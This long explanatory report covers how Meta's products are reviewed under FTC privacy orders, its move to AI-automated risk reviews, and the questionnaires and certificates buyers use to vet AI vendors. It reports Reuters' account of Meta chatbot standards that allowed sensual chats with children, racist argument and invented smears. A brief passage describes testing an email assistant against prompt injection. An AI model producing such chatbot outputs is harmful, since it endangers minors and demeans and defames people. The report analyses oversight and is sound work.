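In its first case against Facebook (Meta's name until 2021), the FTC accused the company of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook denied wrongdoing but settled. Under the settlement, which the FTC made final in August 2012, the company had to stop misleading users about privacy and run a "comprehensive privacy program". EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order* notes that the program had to address the risks of both new and existing products, and that outside auditors had to certify it every two years for 20 years.

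None of this prevented the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A personality quiz on Facebook collected data from roughly 87 million profiles, and the data ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. When it announced a second settlement, the FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had generally not screened app developers before giving them users' data. According to the FTC, developers only had to accept Facebook's terms when they registered, and Facebook enforced those terms inconsistently, often more gently when it was making money from the developer. If the FTC was right, Facebook relied on promises it rarely checked, even though it was under an order that required outside audits.

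Facebook paid $5 billion and accepted stricter terms, which took effect in April 2020. Two of the Federal Trade Commission's five commissioners voted against the deal because they thought it did too little to fix the underlying problems.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) is unusually specific about what a launch review must contain. Before Meta introduces any new or modified product, service or practice, it must assess the risks to users' personal information, the safeguards against those risks, and whether users get proper notice. It must also record whether the reviewers approved the change, approved it with conditions or rejected it.

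Meta must write a longer Privacy Review Statement for any change that poses a "material risk", such as a feature for children or one that uses health data. The statement must cover the risks and safeguards, and list every other safeguard the company knew of but did not adopt, with the reason for each. Microsoft publishes nothing comparable. Outsiders could learn a great deal from these statements about how strict Meta's reviewers are, but the statements go only to the chief executive and the assessor, and to the FTC if it asks.

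The assessor is an outside professional whom the company selects and the FTC must approve. The first assessment covered 180 days, and later ones cover two years each, for 20 years. The assessor must gather evidence independently, and no finding may rest primarily on what Meta's managers say. The FTC can remove the assessor, but Meta can do so only if a committee of independent directors agrees. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify every quarter that the company is complying, and he faces personal civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely. Few of the private checks that firms run on AI have comparable legal backing, although the FTC later imposed some similar duties on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition.

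The order protects personal information, so a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice without misusing any data could pass a privacy review. The passage on privacy reviews does not require a person to conduct them, and another clause requires the company to update its programme in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods" of controlling risk. Automating the reviews is therefore not an obvious breach, though Meta would still have to show that they assess what the order requires.

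### The process Meta built

According to Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, the company has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, and over 3,000 employees work mainly on privacy. They review an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month, or about 17,000 a year. Microsoft's total of nearly 2,500 covers only generative AI, so comparing the two figures reveals little about which company is more thorough.

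Meta describes a process in which privacy experts from several departments examine a project and decide what must change before launch. A later verification review checks that the engineers have built the safeguards they agreed to. This addresses a common weakness of conditional approvals, which is that a busy team may forget the conditions once it has the approval.

If the product team and the reviewers disagree, the dispute goes to senior product and policy managers and ultimately to Zuckerberg. In 2019 the FTC said its settlement would end his "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. The directors' committee oversees the programme, and Zuckerberg cannot fire the compliance officers who run it, but he still appears to make the final decision on disputed products.

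The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment, covering October 2020 to April 2021. According to the legal news service MLex, Protiviti's 230-page report found that Facebook had invested heavily but that "substantial additional work is required". Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) stressed how fully the company had cooperated and called the report the first step in a long process. The public learned little about the specific faults. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes a version of the report with several paragraphs blacked out in the passage about the documents Protiviti had examined. A Facebook spokesman said the redactions protected confidential commercial information.

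In May 2023 the FTC (2023) cited Protiviti's findings when it proposed a much tougher order. It also alleged that Messenger Kids had let some children talk to people their parents had not approved, and that some app developers had kept access to user data after Facebook promised to cut them off. The proposal would bar Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the company's privacy programme had no material gaps. It would also bar Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta makes more than a thousand changes a month, so a freeze on launches could hurt it more than a fine. The company has contested the proposal ever since.

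### Instant decisions

Until 2025, people conducted almost all of Meta's reviews. In May of that year, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, described internal documents that set out a plan to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments. The plan covered both the privacy reviews and "integrity" reviews, which deal with matters such as violent content and falsehoods.

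Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself verifies that it has met them, then launches. People still review some projects, such as those that raise new risks or on which the team wants more feedback, but the product team decides whether to request a human review. Previously, risk assessors had to approve every update before it went out to Meta's billions of users.

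Suppose a team wants to let users share their location with friends. Its engineers might correctly answer every question about how the app stores the data and for how long, but not think of a user whose violent former partner is on the friends list. An experienced reviewer would probably ask about that. The automated system might also flag the risk, but only if its designers had anticipated it or the AI recognised it from the team's description.

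Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. These accounts are compatible, since most changes in a sensitive area may be trivial, and Meta may not have adopted everything it was considering. But the initial sorting is very important, because if a team describes a risky project as routine, the safeguards for risky projects may never apply to it.

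Meta may treat European users differently. It said in an internal announcement that its Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions and oversight for products and user data in the European Union. Allyn and Bond point to EU laws such as the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to police content more strictly. Meta did not promise in the announcement that a person would review each European launch.

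Soon afterwards, in October 2025, Meta laid off more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance and privacy, told employees in a memo that standardised, automated reviews had given more accurate results and that the company needed fewer people in some roles. The affected teams seem to have included those responsible for complying with the FTC settlement. Radical Compliance cautions against blaming AI for the cuts, because the public parts of the memo referred to automation in general and Meta had hired very quickly in the early 2020s.

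### Meta's account in 2026

Meta described the new system in March 2026 in Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. The company was turning its privacy review into a "Risk Review" that also covers safety, security and legal requirements. It now conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year.

AI fills in much of the paperwork before a review starts, a job that used to take experts hours. It finds the legal requirements that apply to a product, scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code, and suggests fixes. In most cases it does "a first pass", while experts check its work for accuracy and concentrate on novel or high-impact cases. Protti's stated goal is for manual work to be "the fallback".

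This sounds more cautious than the system in NPR's documents, where the AI issued a decision and the team could launch once it had met the requirements. Whether it is depends on how many of the AI's first passes an expert checks, and Protti gives no figure. If experts check every one, people still review every launch, only faster, but if they check a small sample, most launches go ahead on the AI's judgement, much as NPR described. A small sample is more likely, given the words "fallback" and "not the default" and the earlier job cuts.

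Automatic form-filling might help with the weakness in the questionnaire, because a team has less opportunity to leave out something awkward if the AI drafts the answers from the project's code and design documents. It could also make the weakness worse, because a hurried product manager may accept an incorrect draft.

### Whether automation makes the reviews worse

A former Meta executive told Allyn and Bond that the new process creates higher risks if it means faster launches with less scrutiny and opposition. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

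Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), writing for the advocacy group EPIC in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, also argue that an AI trained on Meta's past reviews will learn to approve whatever Meta used to approve, including its mistakes. This worry is serious because Meta says it has automated parts of privacy review by drawing on earlier reviews of similar projects. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji go too far when they add that AI cannot identify new risks at all. A language model can raise a danger that no earlier reviewer mentioned, though it is unclear how reliably.

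Meta argues that its checks now come earlier and apply the same standards to every team. That would be an improvement, because a privacy fault is easier to fix in a design than in a finished product, and two human reviewers may treat the same feature differently. Protiviti had also found gaps in the old system, in which people did the reviews. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, but that people should act as a check on it.

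Both sides could be right, because automated checks may well be better at catching familiar problems, such as a missing consent screen, and worse at identifying how someone could misuse a new product. Meta could test this by giving experienced reviewers a random sample of the AI's approvals, without telling them what the AI had decided, and counting the serious risks they found. It would need to do the same with approvals by human reviewers, because people miss things too. Even a low error rate could matter. With 1,400 reviews a month and nine in ten of them automated, a hypothetical 1% rate of serious misses would let through about 150 faulty launches a year.

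Meta could also compare outcomes after launch, such as how often it had to withdraw or repair a feature, before and after the change. It would have to compare projects of similar risk, since a raw count of incidents would rise if Meta launched more features or got better at detecting problems. Other useful figures are how often the AI refers a project to a person and how often an audit finds that a team's answers were wrong. Meta says that it audits the automated decisions, so it probably has some of these figures, but it has published none of them.

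The FTC's assessor is in the best position to get them. Counted in two-year periods from the first assessment, the current period began in late April 2025, as the automation was spreading through the company, and should end in April 2027. The assessor's report should reach the FTC within about ten weeks after that. If the FTC redacts it as heavily as the first one, the public may still not learn whether the automated reviews work.

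### The rules for chatbots

Some of Meta's standards were plainly unsound, although the argument over automation assumes that the standards behind the reviews are sound. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* described an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors what behaviour to accept when they built and trained Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to the full story, carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

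The standards allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The standards also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent a damaging medical story about a living member of the British royal family if the chatbot said it was untrue.

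Other rules were much stricter. Chatbots could not give definitive medical, legal or financial advice or encourage users to break the law, and they had to refuse requests for nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift. The document clearly reflected some detailed thought about harm, including where to limit romantic conversations with children, but Meta later said that limit was in the wrong place.

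The approved document allowed flirtatious replies to children, whereas reviews usually fail because nobody notices a danger. A contractor judging chatbot replies by these rules would have marked such a reply as acceptable, and a tester using them would have passed the chatbot that produced it. Automation would not have helped, because an AI reviewer that applied the rules perfectly would have approved the same behaviour every time. This is a drawback of the consistency Meta values. The FTC's order was also unlikely to catch the problem, because it concerns what Meta does with children's data rather than what its chatbots say to them.

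Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children, Meta removed them before the story appeared. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which already prohibited content that sexualises children. If so, three departments had approved rules that contradicted company policy. Stone also said Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters questioned, and declined to release the updated document.

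After Reuters published its story, Meta changed its products as well as its rules. The Decoder (2025) reported that the company updated its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers and discussions of self-harm with them. Self-harm was not the main subject of the story, so Meta had evidently looked beyond the passages that embarrassed it.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite other reporting that Zuckerberg largely ignored staff who objected to letting minors use chatbots capable of romantic and sexual role play. If that reporting is accurate, better reviewers would not have been enough, because the company's chief executive had already heard the objection and gone ahead.

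### Who oversees the settlement

The tougher order the FTC proposed in 2023 has not taken effect, because Meta disputes the agency's power to impose it. Federal judge Timothy Kelly approved the $5 billion settlement in 2020 with the FTC's new terms attached. Meta argues that this put the terms under the court's control, so the FTC cannot change them by itself.

Kelly rejected the argument in November 2023. He ruled that the attachment was not part of his order and that he had no jurisdiction over changes to it. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024) likewise concluded that the commission could modify the terms, subject to Meta's appeal. Meta had brought a separate constitutional challenge, but the courts refused to halt the FTC's case while that challenge proceeded.

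Meta then won its appeal on jurisdiction. On 16 May 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Kelly's order did include the attachment and that his court therefore kept jurisdiction over enforcement of the settlement, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2025). The case went back to the trial court, where Meta renewed its request to stop the FTC. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reported that the government replied in April 2026 that Meta had negotiated the settlement under a law that lets the FTC modify its own orders, subject to later review by judges. At a hearing on 12 November 2026, Meta's lawyer told the judge that the trial court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

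The 2020 duties to review products and hire an assessor still apply during the dispute. If the FTC wins, its commissioners can impose stricter terms by a vote, which Meta can challenge later; if Meta wins, the FTC will probably have to persuade a judge first. The 2023 proposal came before the automation and does not mention it. But under the proposed freeze, Meta could launch nothing until the assessor was satisfied with the whole privacy programme, which would make the assessor's opinion of the automated system decisive.

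States can act without the FTC. On 21 October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, five times the federal penalty (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). A jury had found that Facebook's public statements about how it handled personal data violated the state's consumer-protection laws more than 43 million times. The jury rejected the state's claim that Facebook had also lied about removing harmful content. The case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal and did not test Meta's current reviews. But it shows how expensive a false assurance about privacy can be, and Meta's descriptions of its review process are also assurances about privacy. Meta plans to appeal and could persuade a higher court to reduce the number of violations.

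## The standard questionnaires sent to AI vendors

Microsoft and Meta review products they build themselves, but a company that buys AI usually has to ask the vendor about its testing. Many buyers use a standard form. Three widely used forms now include AI questions: the Cloud Security Alliance's AI-CAIQ, the SIG from Shared Assessments, and HECVAT, which universities use. American cities have their own form, the AI FactSheet.

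### Why buyers share forms

Five large banks, the big four consulting firms and several important vendors founded Shared Assessments in 2005. The banks bought from many of the same vendors and asked them the same security questions. With a common form, the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire, a vendor could "complete once and share many times", as Shared Assessments puts it. The organisation has since said that companies exchange more than 100,000 SIGs a year.

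A standard questionnaire could save vendors a lot of time. Companies that sell software for answering questionnaires estimate that a vendor spends 20 to 40 hours on each one. At that rate, a vendor with ten customers would spend 200 to 400 hours if each customer wrote its own form, but would do most of the work only once if all ten accepted the same form. The software companies have a reason to exaggerate the hours, but even half as many would burden a small vendor with no compliance team.

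A shared form also helps buyers who would not know what to ask. A small college with no expert on attacks against language models can use questions written by volunteers from other universities and technology companies. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* adds that the form helps security, privacy, accessibility, procurement and legal staff work together. A similar form might have helped FinCo, the financial firm whose departments each wrote their own review criteria.

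The publishers' best argument for a common questionnaire is probably that it sets a minimum standard. A vendor that has to give fifty customers the same embarrassing "no" has a good reason to fix the problem. If vendors do fix such problems, the questionnaire can improve a product even when no single buyer would have refused it.

Shared forms have not ended the duplication, because buyers add their own questions and different industries prefer different forms. In November 2026, 21 years after the banks founded Shared Assessments, *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology* (Jaeger, 2026) reported the launch of another voluntary body to simplify these assessments in finance.

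### The three forms

| | AI-CAIQ | SIG | HECVAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Cloud Security Alliance | Shared Assessments, part of OneTrust | EDUCAUSE |
| Current edition | 1.1 (June 2026) | Product Release 2027 | 4.1.6 |
| Questions | 320 | 128, 627 or 1,936, depending on the version (2025 edition) | About 320 |
| AI content | The whole form | One of 21 subject areas | About 30 questions |
| Usual answer | Yes or no, with a justification | Mostly yes or no, with comments and files | Mostly yes or no, with details |
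| Price | Free | $7,000 a year, or included in membership | Free to universities and their vendors |

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry group that began with cloud computing, publishes the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). The form turns a longer document, the AI Controls Matrix, into questions. A control is a safeguard or procedure, such as checking that nobody has tampered with a model. Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) has 247 controls in 18 domains. One of the form's sample questions is whether the vendor reviews its audit policies every year. A vendor can truthfully answer yes after reviewing a bad policy and keeping it, so the form also has a section where the vendor justifies its answers and provides evidence.

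The matrix deals sensibly with the fact that AI vendors often did not build the model they use. CSA's guidance divides the work between the model's developer, the company that builds an application on it, the company that runs the service, the cloud host and the customer. The vendor of the insurer's email assistant, for example, may know nothing about how another company chose the model's training data. The insurer would then need answers from both companies, and would have to carry out some controls itself.

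A vendor can submit its answers to CSA's public STAR Registry. Level 1 of the "STAR for AI" programme is a self-assessment, and Level 2 requires an audit by an outside firm. One Level 1 entry covers AI Hub, OneShield software that insurers can use for tasks such as handling claims. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025) dates from 4 November 2025, so its answers follow an earlier edition of the form. Anyone can look up the listing, whereas most completed questionnaires are shared only between the buyer and the vendor.

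The SIG (Standardized Information Gathering) questionnaire covers nearly everything a large company might ask a supplier, from network security to environmental policy. It comes in three sizes. Shared Assessments' *Which SIG Should I Use?* (2023) recommends the shortest, SIG Lite, for lower-risk suppliers and SIG Core for those that hold highly sensitive data or provide a critical service. A buyer can also make a custom version by picking questions from the full library. The question counts in the table come from *SIG 2025* by Mitratech, a software company that licenses the form. Another Mitratech page lists 133 questions for SIG Lite and 810 for SIG Core, probably for a different edition.

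AI has been one of the SIG's subject areas for several years. The 2026 edition, released in September 2025, added references to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* presents this as a way to assess how vendors collect data and how they train, deploy and monitor models. Mitratech's *SIG 2026* calls it the edition's most significant addition. But a reference mainly shows the buyer which part of the standard a question relates to, and the question itself may be unchanged. LogicGate (2026), another software company, found only a few new questions and some rewording in that year's SIG Lite.

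OneTrust, which owns Shared Assessments, sells software for vetting suppliers and so competes with other companies that license the SIG. The chief executives of both organisations address this conflict of interest in a signed statement, *Preserving Trust* (Heyman and Moyad, 2026), where they promise that OneTrust gets no special prices, early access or confidential data about members. The safeguards they list do not cover who decides what goes into the questionnaire, although Shared Assessments says elsewhere that its members help to write and check the questions.

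The Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT) belongs to EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, and volunteers maintain its questions and scoring. Version 4 added questions about AI and a set on privacy from a group of university privacy officers, according to Campus Technology's *Educause HECVAT Vendor Assessment Tool Gets an Upgrade* (2025). Of the three forms, it is the only one whose AI questions a small organisation could realistically read in an afternoon and use without paying or hiring a specialist.

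### What the questions protect

The SIG's subject areas give a rough idea of what buyers worry about. The table below groups all 21 areas, as listed in Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire*, by what their titles suggest they mainly protect. It also gives a paraphrase of a typical AI question from HECVAT for each group.

| What it protects | SIG subject areas | A typical AI question |
|---|---|---|
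| The buyer's data | 2 (information management, privacy) | Does what users type influence the model? |
| The buyer's legal position | 1 (compliance) | Do your contracts with other companies cover their use of AI on our data? |
| The security and continuity of the system | 15 (such as access control, networks, servers and suppliers) | Do you limit what the language model is allowed to do by default? |
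| The quality of the output | 0 | Do you check training data before using it? |
| People affected by decisions | 0 | Can users opt out of the AI? |
| Several of these | 3 (AI, enterprise risk, and environmental and social policy) | Can you switch the AI features off quickly after an incident? |

This method is crude because the areas differ in length and their titles may not reflect everything they cover. The AI area can include questions about fairness, and privacy rules protect the people the data describes as well as the buyer. Still, 15 of the 21 areas concern security or continuity, and none is mainly about whether the product gives correct answers.

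The AI Controls Matrix also includes many ordinary security controls. Bregkou compares it with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that leaves general computer security to other certificates. Of the matrix's 247 controls, 104 have no counterpart in AIUC-1, and 97 of those cover conventional matters such as physical security, staff and laptops. So about two-fifths of the matrix would apply equally to a company that sold no AI. The model security domain, which covers threats such as poisoned training data and stolen models, has 13 controls, though other domains also contain AI controls.

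Security deserves a lot of space in these forms because an assistant that leaks customers' medical claims does serious harm. But the emphasis also reflects the interests of the company that sends the questionnaire. An insurer has to notify its customers and may face a lawsuit if the vendor loses its data. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a policy does not cover a burst pipe, the customer suffers first, and the insurer may never find out.

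A long questionnaire can also give a misleading impression of legal coverage. CSA compared its matrix with the EU AI Act and found that 50 of the 247 controls fully match something in the Act, 112 match partly and 85 have no match. These figures show how much of the matrix appears in the Act, but a buyer concerned about compliance needs to know how much of the Act the matrix covers. CSA says the unmatched controls are mostly security measures that the Act does not prescribe, but this does not tell the buyer which legal duties the questionnaire leaves out.

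CSA is now extending the matrix with a Catastrophic Risk Annex. According to Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*, the annex will cover loss of human oversight and uncontrolled AI behaviour, with an emphasis on what auditors can test in systems already in use. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety work, is supporting the annex, and the rollout runs from June 2026 to December 2027. If the annex leads to real tests of how agents behave, it would give buyers evidence that the yes-or-no questions do not provide.

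### How a buyer checks an answer

Suppose the insurer asks whether the vendor protects its assistant against prompt injection, which here could arrive in customers' emails, and the vendor ticks "yes". The insurer learns very little, because the vendor could truthfully give that answer after adding a single filter or after months of testing.

A written explanation is better. The vendor might say that it tests every new version against 500 malicious emails, and an engineer at the insurer can judge whether that sounds sensible. The latest test report would be better still, with a date, the version tested and the number of attacks that succeeded. An outside auditor could confirm that the vendor runs the tests. The insurer could also send the assistant some malicious emails of its own during a trial, the only one of these checks that does not depend on the vendor's account.

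That last check does not work for every question. If the vendor promises not to train models on the insurer's emails, the insurer has to rely on the contract, the vendor's records and perhaps an auditor.

Shared Assessments likewise describes the SIG as the "trust" part of its approach and sells a separate set of procedures, the Standardized Control Assessment, for verifying a vendor's controls on site or remotely. A buyer that uses only the SIG has not verified those controls.

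The buyer also has to decide which answers are acceptable. ServiceNow's *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment* warns customers who load the SIG templates into its software that the templates come without correct answers. This is reasonable because a bank and a bakery can tolerate different risks. But two companies can then receive identical answers from a vendor and reach opposite decisions, and a company that never sets its own pass marks is mostly collecting answers without evaluating them.

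HECVAT gives universities more help by calculating a score that weights some questions more heavily than others. An asterisk marks the critical questions. A reviewer can change a question's importance or override whether the form counts an answer as acceptable. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education* also describes a "lite" review, in which the university reviews only the critical questions and gets a separate score for them. The separate score stops a vendor's many good answers from hiding a dangerous one, provided that the volunteers have marked the right questions as critical.

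While the volunteers were preparing version 4, EDUCAUSE Review's *Coming in January* (2024) noted that some of the new privacy questions were subjective and might be hard to score. The same is true of many AI questions. A reviewer can easily mark whether a vendor keeps logs, but may struggle to grade a paragraph on how the vendor handles bias.

Many buyers ask for certificates and audit reports alongside the questionnaire. The University of Toronto's *Usage guide*, for example, tells staff preparing a risk assessment to get a HECVAT, CAIQ, SIG or other security document from the vendor, along with any SOC 2 reports and any papers for ISO 27001, an information security standard.

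### What ISO 42001 and SOC 2 cover

ISO 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation records which ones it applies and why it left out the rest.

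An independent certification body reads the documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that they follow the procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It covers only the part of the business named in its scope, so the insurer should check that the scope includes the email assistant.

An accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. A Type 1 report covers whether the vendor had suitable controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, to test the rule that departing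 employees lose their access, the auditor might pick 25 people who left and check when the vendor closed their accounts.

A good Type 2 report is real evidence because someone outside the vendor has examined records and listed the tests that failed. Buyers should read that list, because an auditor can give a favourable overall opinion despite some failures. They should also check which suppliers' controls the report excludes. A report with no failed tests for the vendor of the email assistant may not cover the company that runs its language model.

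Neither an ISO 42001 certificate nor a SOC 2 report shows how the assistant behaves. An ISO 42001 auditor can confirm that the vendor has a procedure for testing accuracy and has followed it. A SOC 2 auditor can confirm that only authorised engineers can change the software. A vendor could pass both checks even if its assistant misstates a customer's cover in one email out of twenty. Processing integrity is the SOC 2 category that comes closest to covering behaviour, but the auditor may assess it through a control such as "staff review a sample of drafts every week". The auditor would check that the reviews took place but might not judge the drafts.

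The vendor may replace the model the day after the audit. A well-managed company can still release a faulty product, as the logging flaw in Microsoft's certified Copilot suggests. The insurer would learn more about how the assistant handles claims by running a few hundred old emails through it and having experienced claims staff mark the replies.

Certificates can reduce what a buyer learns about AI. EDUCAUSE tells vendors that most universities will accept a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report as "thorough and authoritative", and that many will consider alternatives to the HECVAT questionnaire. This saves everyone time with ordinary software, but a university that accepts the report instead of HECVAT for an AI product may never ask the 30 or so AI questions that EDUCAUSE added.

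### Microsoft's rules for its suppliers

A very large buyer can turn its questions into obligations. Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme covers suppliers that handle personal data or Microsoft's confidential information. Each supplier fills in a profile of its work, which determines which of Microsoft's Data Protection Requirements apply. The supplier then declares every year that it complies. Suppliers doing riskier work also need an independent assessment.

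Microsoft's requirements include a section for suppliers that provide AI systems. These suppliers must make a specific person or group responsible for overseeing the system, train the staff who work with it, and have a plan for AI incidents that includes telling Microsoft. They must also attack their own system to find weaknesses and fix them before deployment. Alongside the requirements, Microsoft describes the kind of evidence that would show compliance, so suppliers know more about what Microsoft wants than they would from a yes-or-no question.

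Suppose a translation agency provides Microsoft with an AI system that drafts help pages, and pays another firm to edit the drafts. The agency needs an incident plan to keep Microsoft's business. If the editing firm handles Microsoft's data, the agency has to impose data-protection duties on that firm through a flow-down clause. The agency will probably use the same incident plan for its other customers. One buyer's rules can therefore affect companies that have never dealt with that buyer.

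Unlike most buyers, Microsoft can enforce these rules, because a supplier that stops complying may get no new orders. A college with one small contract can't make that threat. But the annual declaration is still the supplier's own account of itself, and the requirement to attack-test a system doesn't specify how hard the testers must try. The rules also cover only Microsoft's concerns, so a supplier could satisfy them all with a system that translates poorly.

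### Whether the answers are reliable

There is little public research on whether questionnaire answers predict how secure a vendor is, and even less on whether they predict how well its AI works. Some of the best evidence comes from insurance. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. Clients that said they "hardened" their systems, for instance by switching off functions they did not need, were almost six times less likely to have had a cyber incident than those that did not. Some other safeguards that experts recommend made much less difference.

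This is encouraging, since worthless answers would not have predicted anything, and it suggests that a few good questions may be more useful than several hundred average ones. But companies that harden their systems are probably more careful in other ways too, so hardening may not explain all of the difference. Companies applying for insurance also have a strong reason to be truthful. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy, saying that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor login, and the customer agreed to give the policy up. A vendor answering a sales questionnaire, however, wants to win a contract, and often nobody will check its answers unless something goes wrong.

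Many people in the business have little faith in these questionnaires. Sridhar (2026), in *Nobody Trusts the Security Questionnaire. We Rely on It Anyway*, calls the questionnaire a self-assessment that the sender distrusts. Sridhar founded TrustCloud, which sells compliance software, and so has a commercial interest in this criticism. Still, buyers often ask for outside audit reports as well, which suggests that they share some of the doubt. Universities often have little else to rely on, because they can see almost nothing of a vendor's security from outside.

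Answers also go out of date. EDUCAUSE closed its central index of completed HECVATs for universities on 31 July 2025, partly because many of the forms were old. It asks vendors to update their answers at least once a year. That is reasonable for questions about physical security but slow for AI, where a vendor may change the underlying model several times between updates. A buyer could ask for a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of model changes.

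Software now does more of the work of answering and assessing questionnaires. VISO TRUST, which sells AI for vetting suppliers, announced that its platform could fill in the 2024 SIG automatically, freeing risk staff for more strategic work (*VISO TRUST Integrates Shared Assessments 2024 SIG Questionnaire*, Brilliance Security Magazine). EDUCAUSE Review described generative AI as a promising way to reduce the effort of reviews. CSA offers an AI service, Valid-AI-ted, that grades vendors' self-assessments for its registry.

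A language model can find a failed test on page 71 of a 90-page audit report that a tired analyst would miss, and it can flag answers that contradict the vendor's own documents. But it cannot verify from the documents alone that they are true. If the vendor's AI writes fluent answers and the buyer's AI scores them highly, both companies may finish with a complete file that no employee has read carefully. Vague answers used to warn buyers that a vendor had not thought about a problem, but vendors can now easily use AI to write clear answers without thinking the problem through.

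A vendor answering the 2026 SIG can describe its policy on unapproved AI, but it can't list the tools its employees are using without its knowledge. Mitratech's claim that the questionnaire makes the risk of shadow AI visible and measurable to buyers is therefore hard to believe.

Buyers could check fairly cheaply how accurate vendors' answers are. A university might pick 20 recent AI purchases at random, test five important answers for each, and count how many were wrong. A group of universities could pool their results and drop the questions that nearly every vendor answers "yes" regardless of what it does. Buyers would learn more from this than from another hundred questions, and the questionnaires' publishers are well placed to organise it.

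## What AI vendors tell American cities

A vendor's answers to a private buyer usually stay between the two companies, so outsiders can rarely judge them. American cities are a partial exception because many use a form called the AI FactSheet, and a shared registry holds sheets that vendors have completed. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied 39 of these sheets and found that vendors explained the purpose of their products much better than how well the products worked.

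### The GovAI Coalition and its form

In 2023 the city of San José, California, asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, and the companies were reluctant to answer. Other governments had the same problem, so about 50 agencies met that November to work on it together, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. A vendor can ignore one city's questions more easily than questions from several hundred possible customers. By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, and San José's council had voted to turn it into an independent non-profit, according to Andrews's *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (2026).

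The coalition published the FactSheet in March 2024, along with templates for policies and contracts. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, called the FactSheet and the standard contract clauses critical to reforming how governments buy AI, though it disclosed that one of its writers worked on AI for San José.

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a two-page form with 23 questions that vendors answer in their own words. Some cover the data behind the system, its current performance, its biases and the conditions under which it performs poorly. Another is whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency can read the study. Certificates such as SOC 2 share a single line with other data-protection matters. The FactSheet therefore focuses far more on the AI's behaviour than the questionnaires common among private buyers do.

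Some governments include it in a formal tender, as the DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* does, while others send it to a vendor during early talks. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies use it.

The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, an earlier version of its fact sheet, warned vendors that their answers might become public. The coalition now runs a public, searchable registry of completed sheets, although it restricts access to some. Its registry committee set a goal of 100 sheets, according to the coalition's *Committees & Working Groups* page. The researchers collected 39 sheets through October 2025, which suggests that many vendors either give their sheets directly to buyers or never write one.

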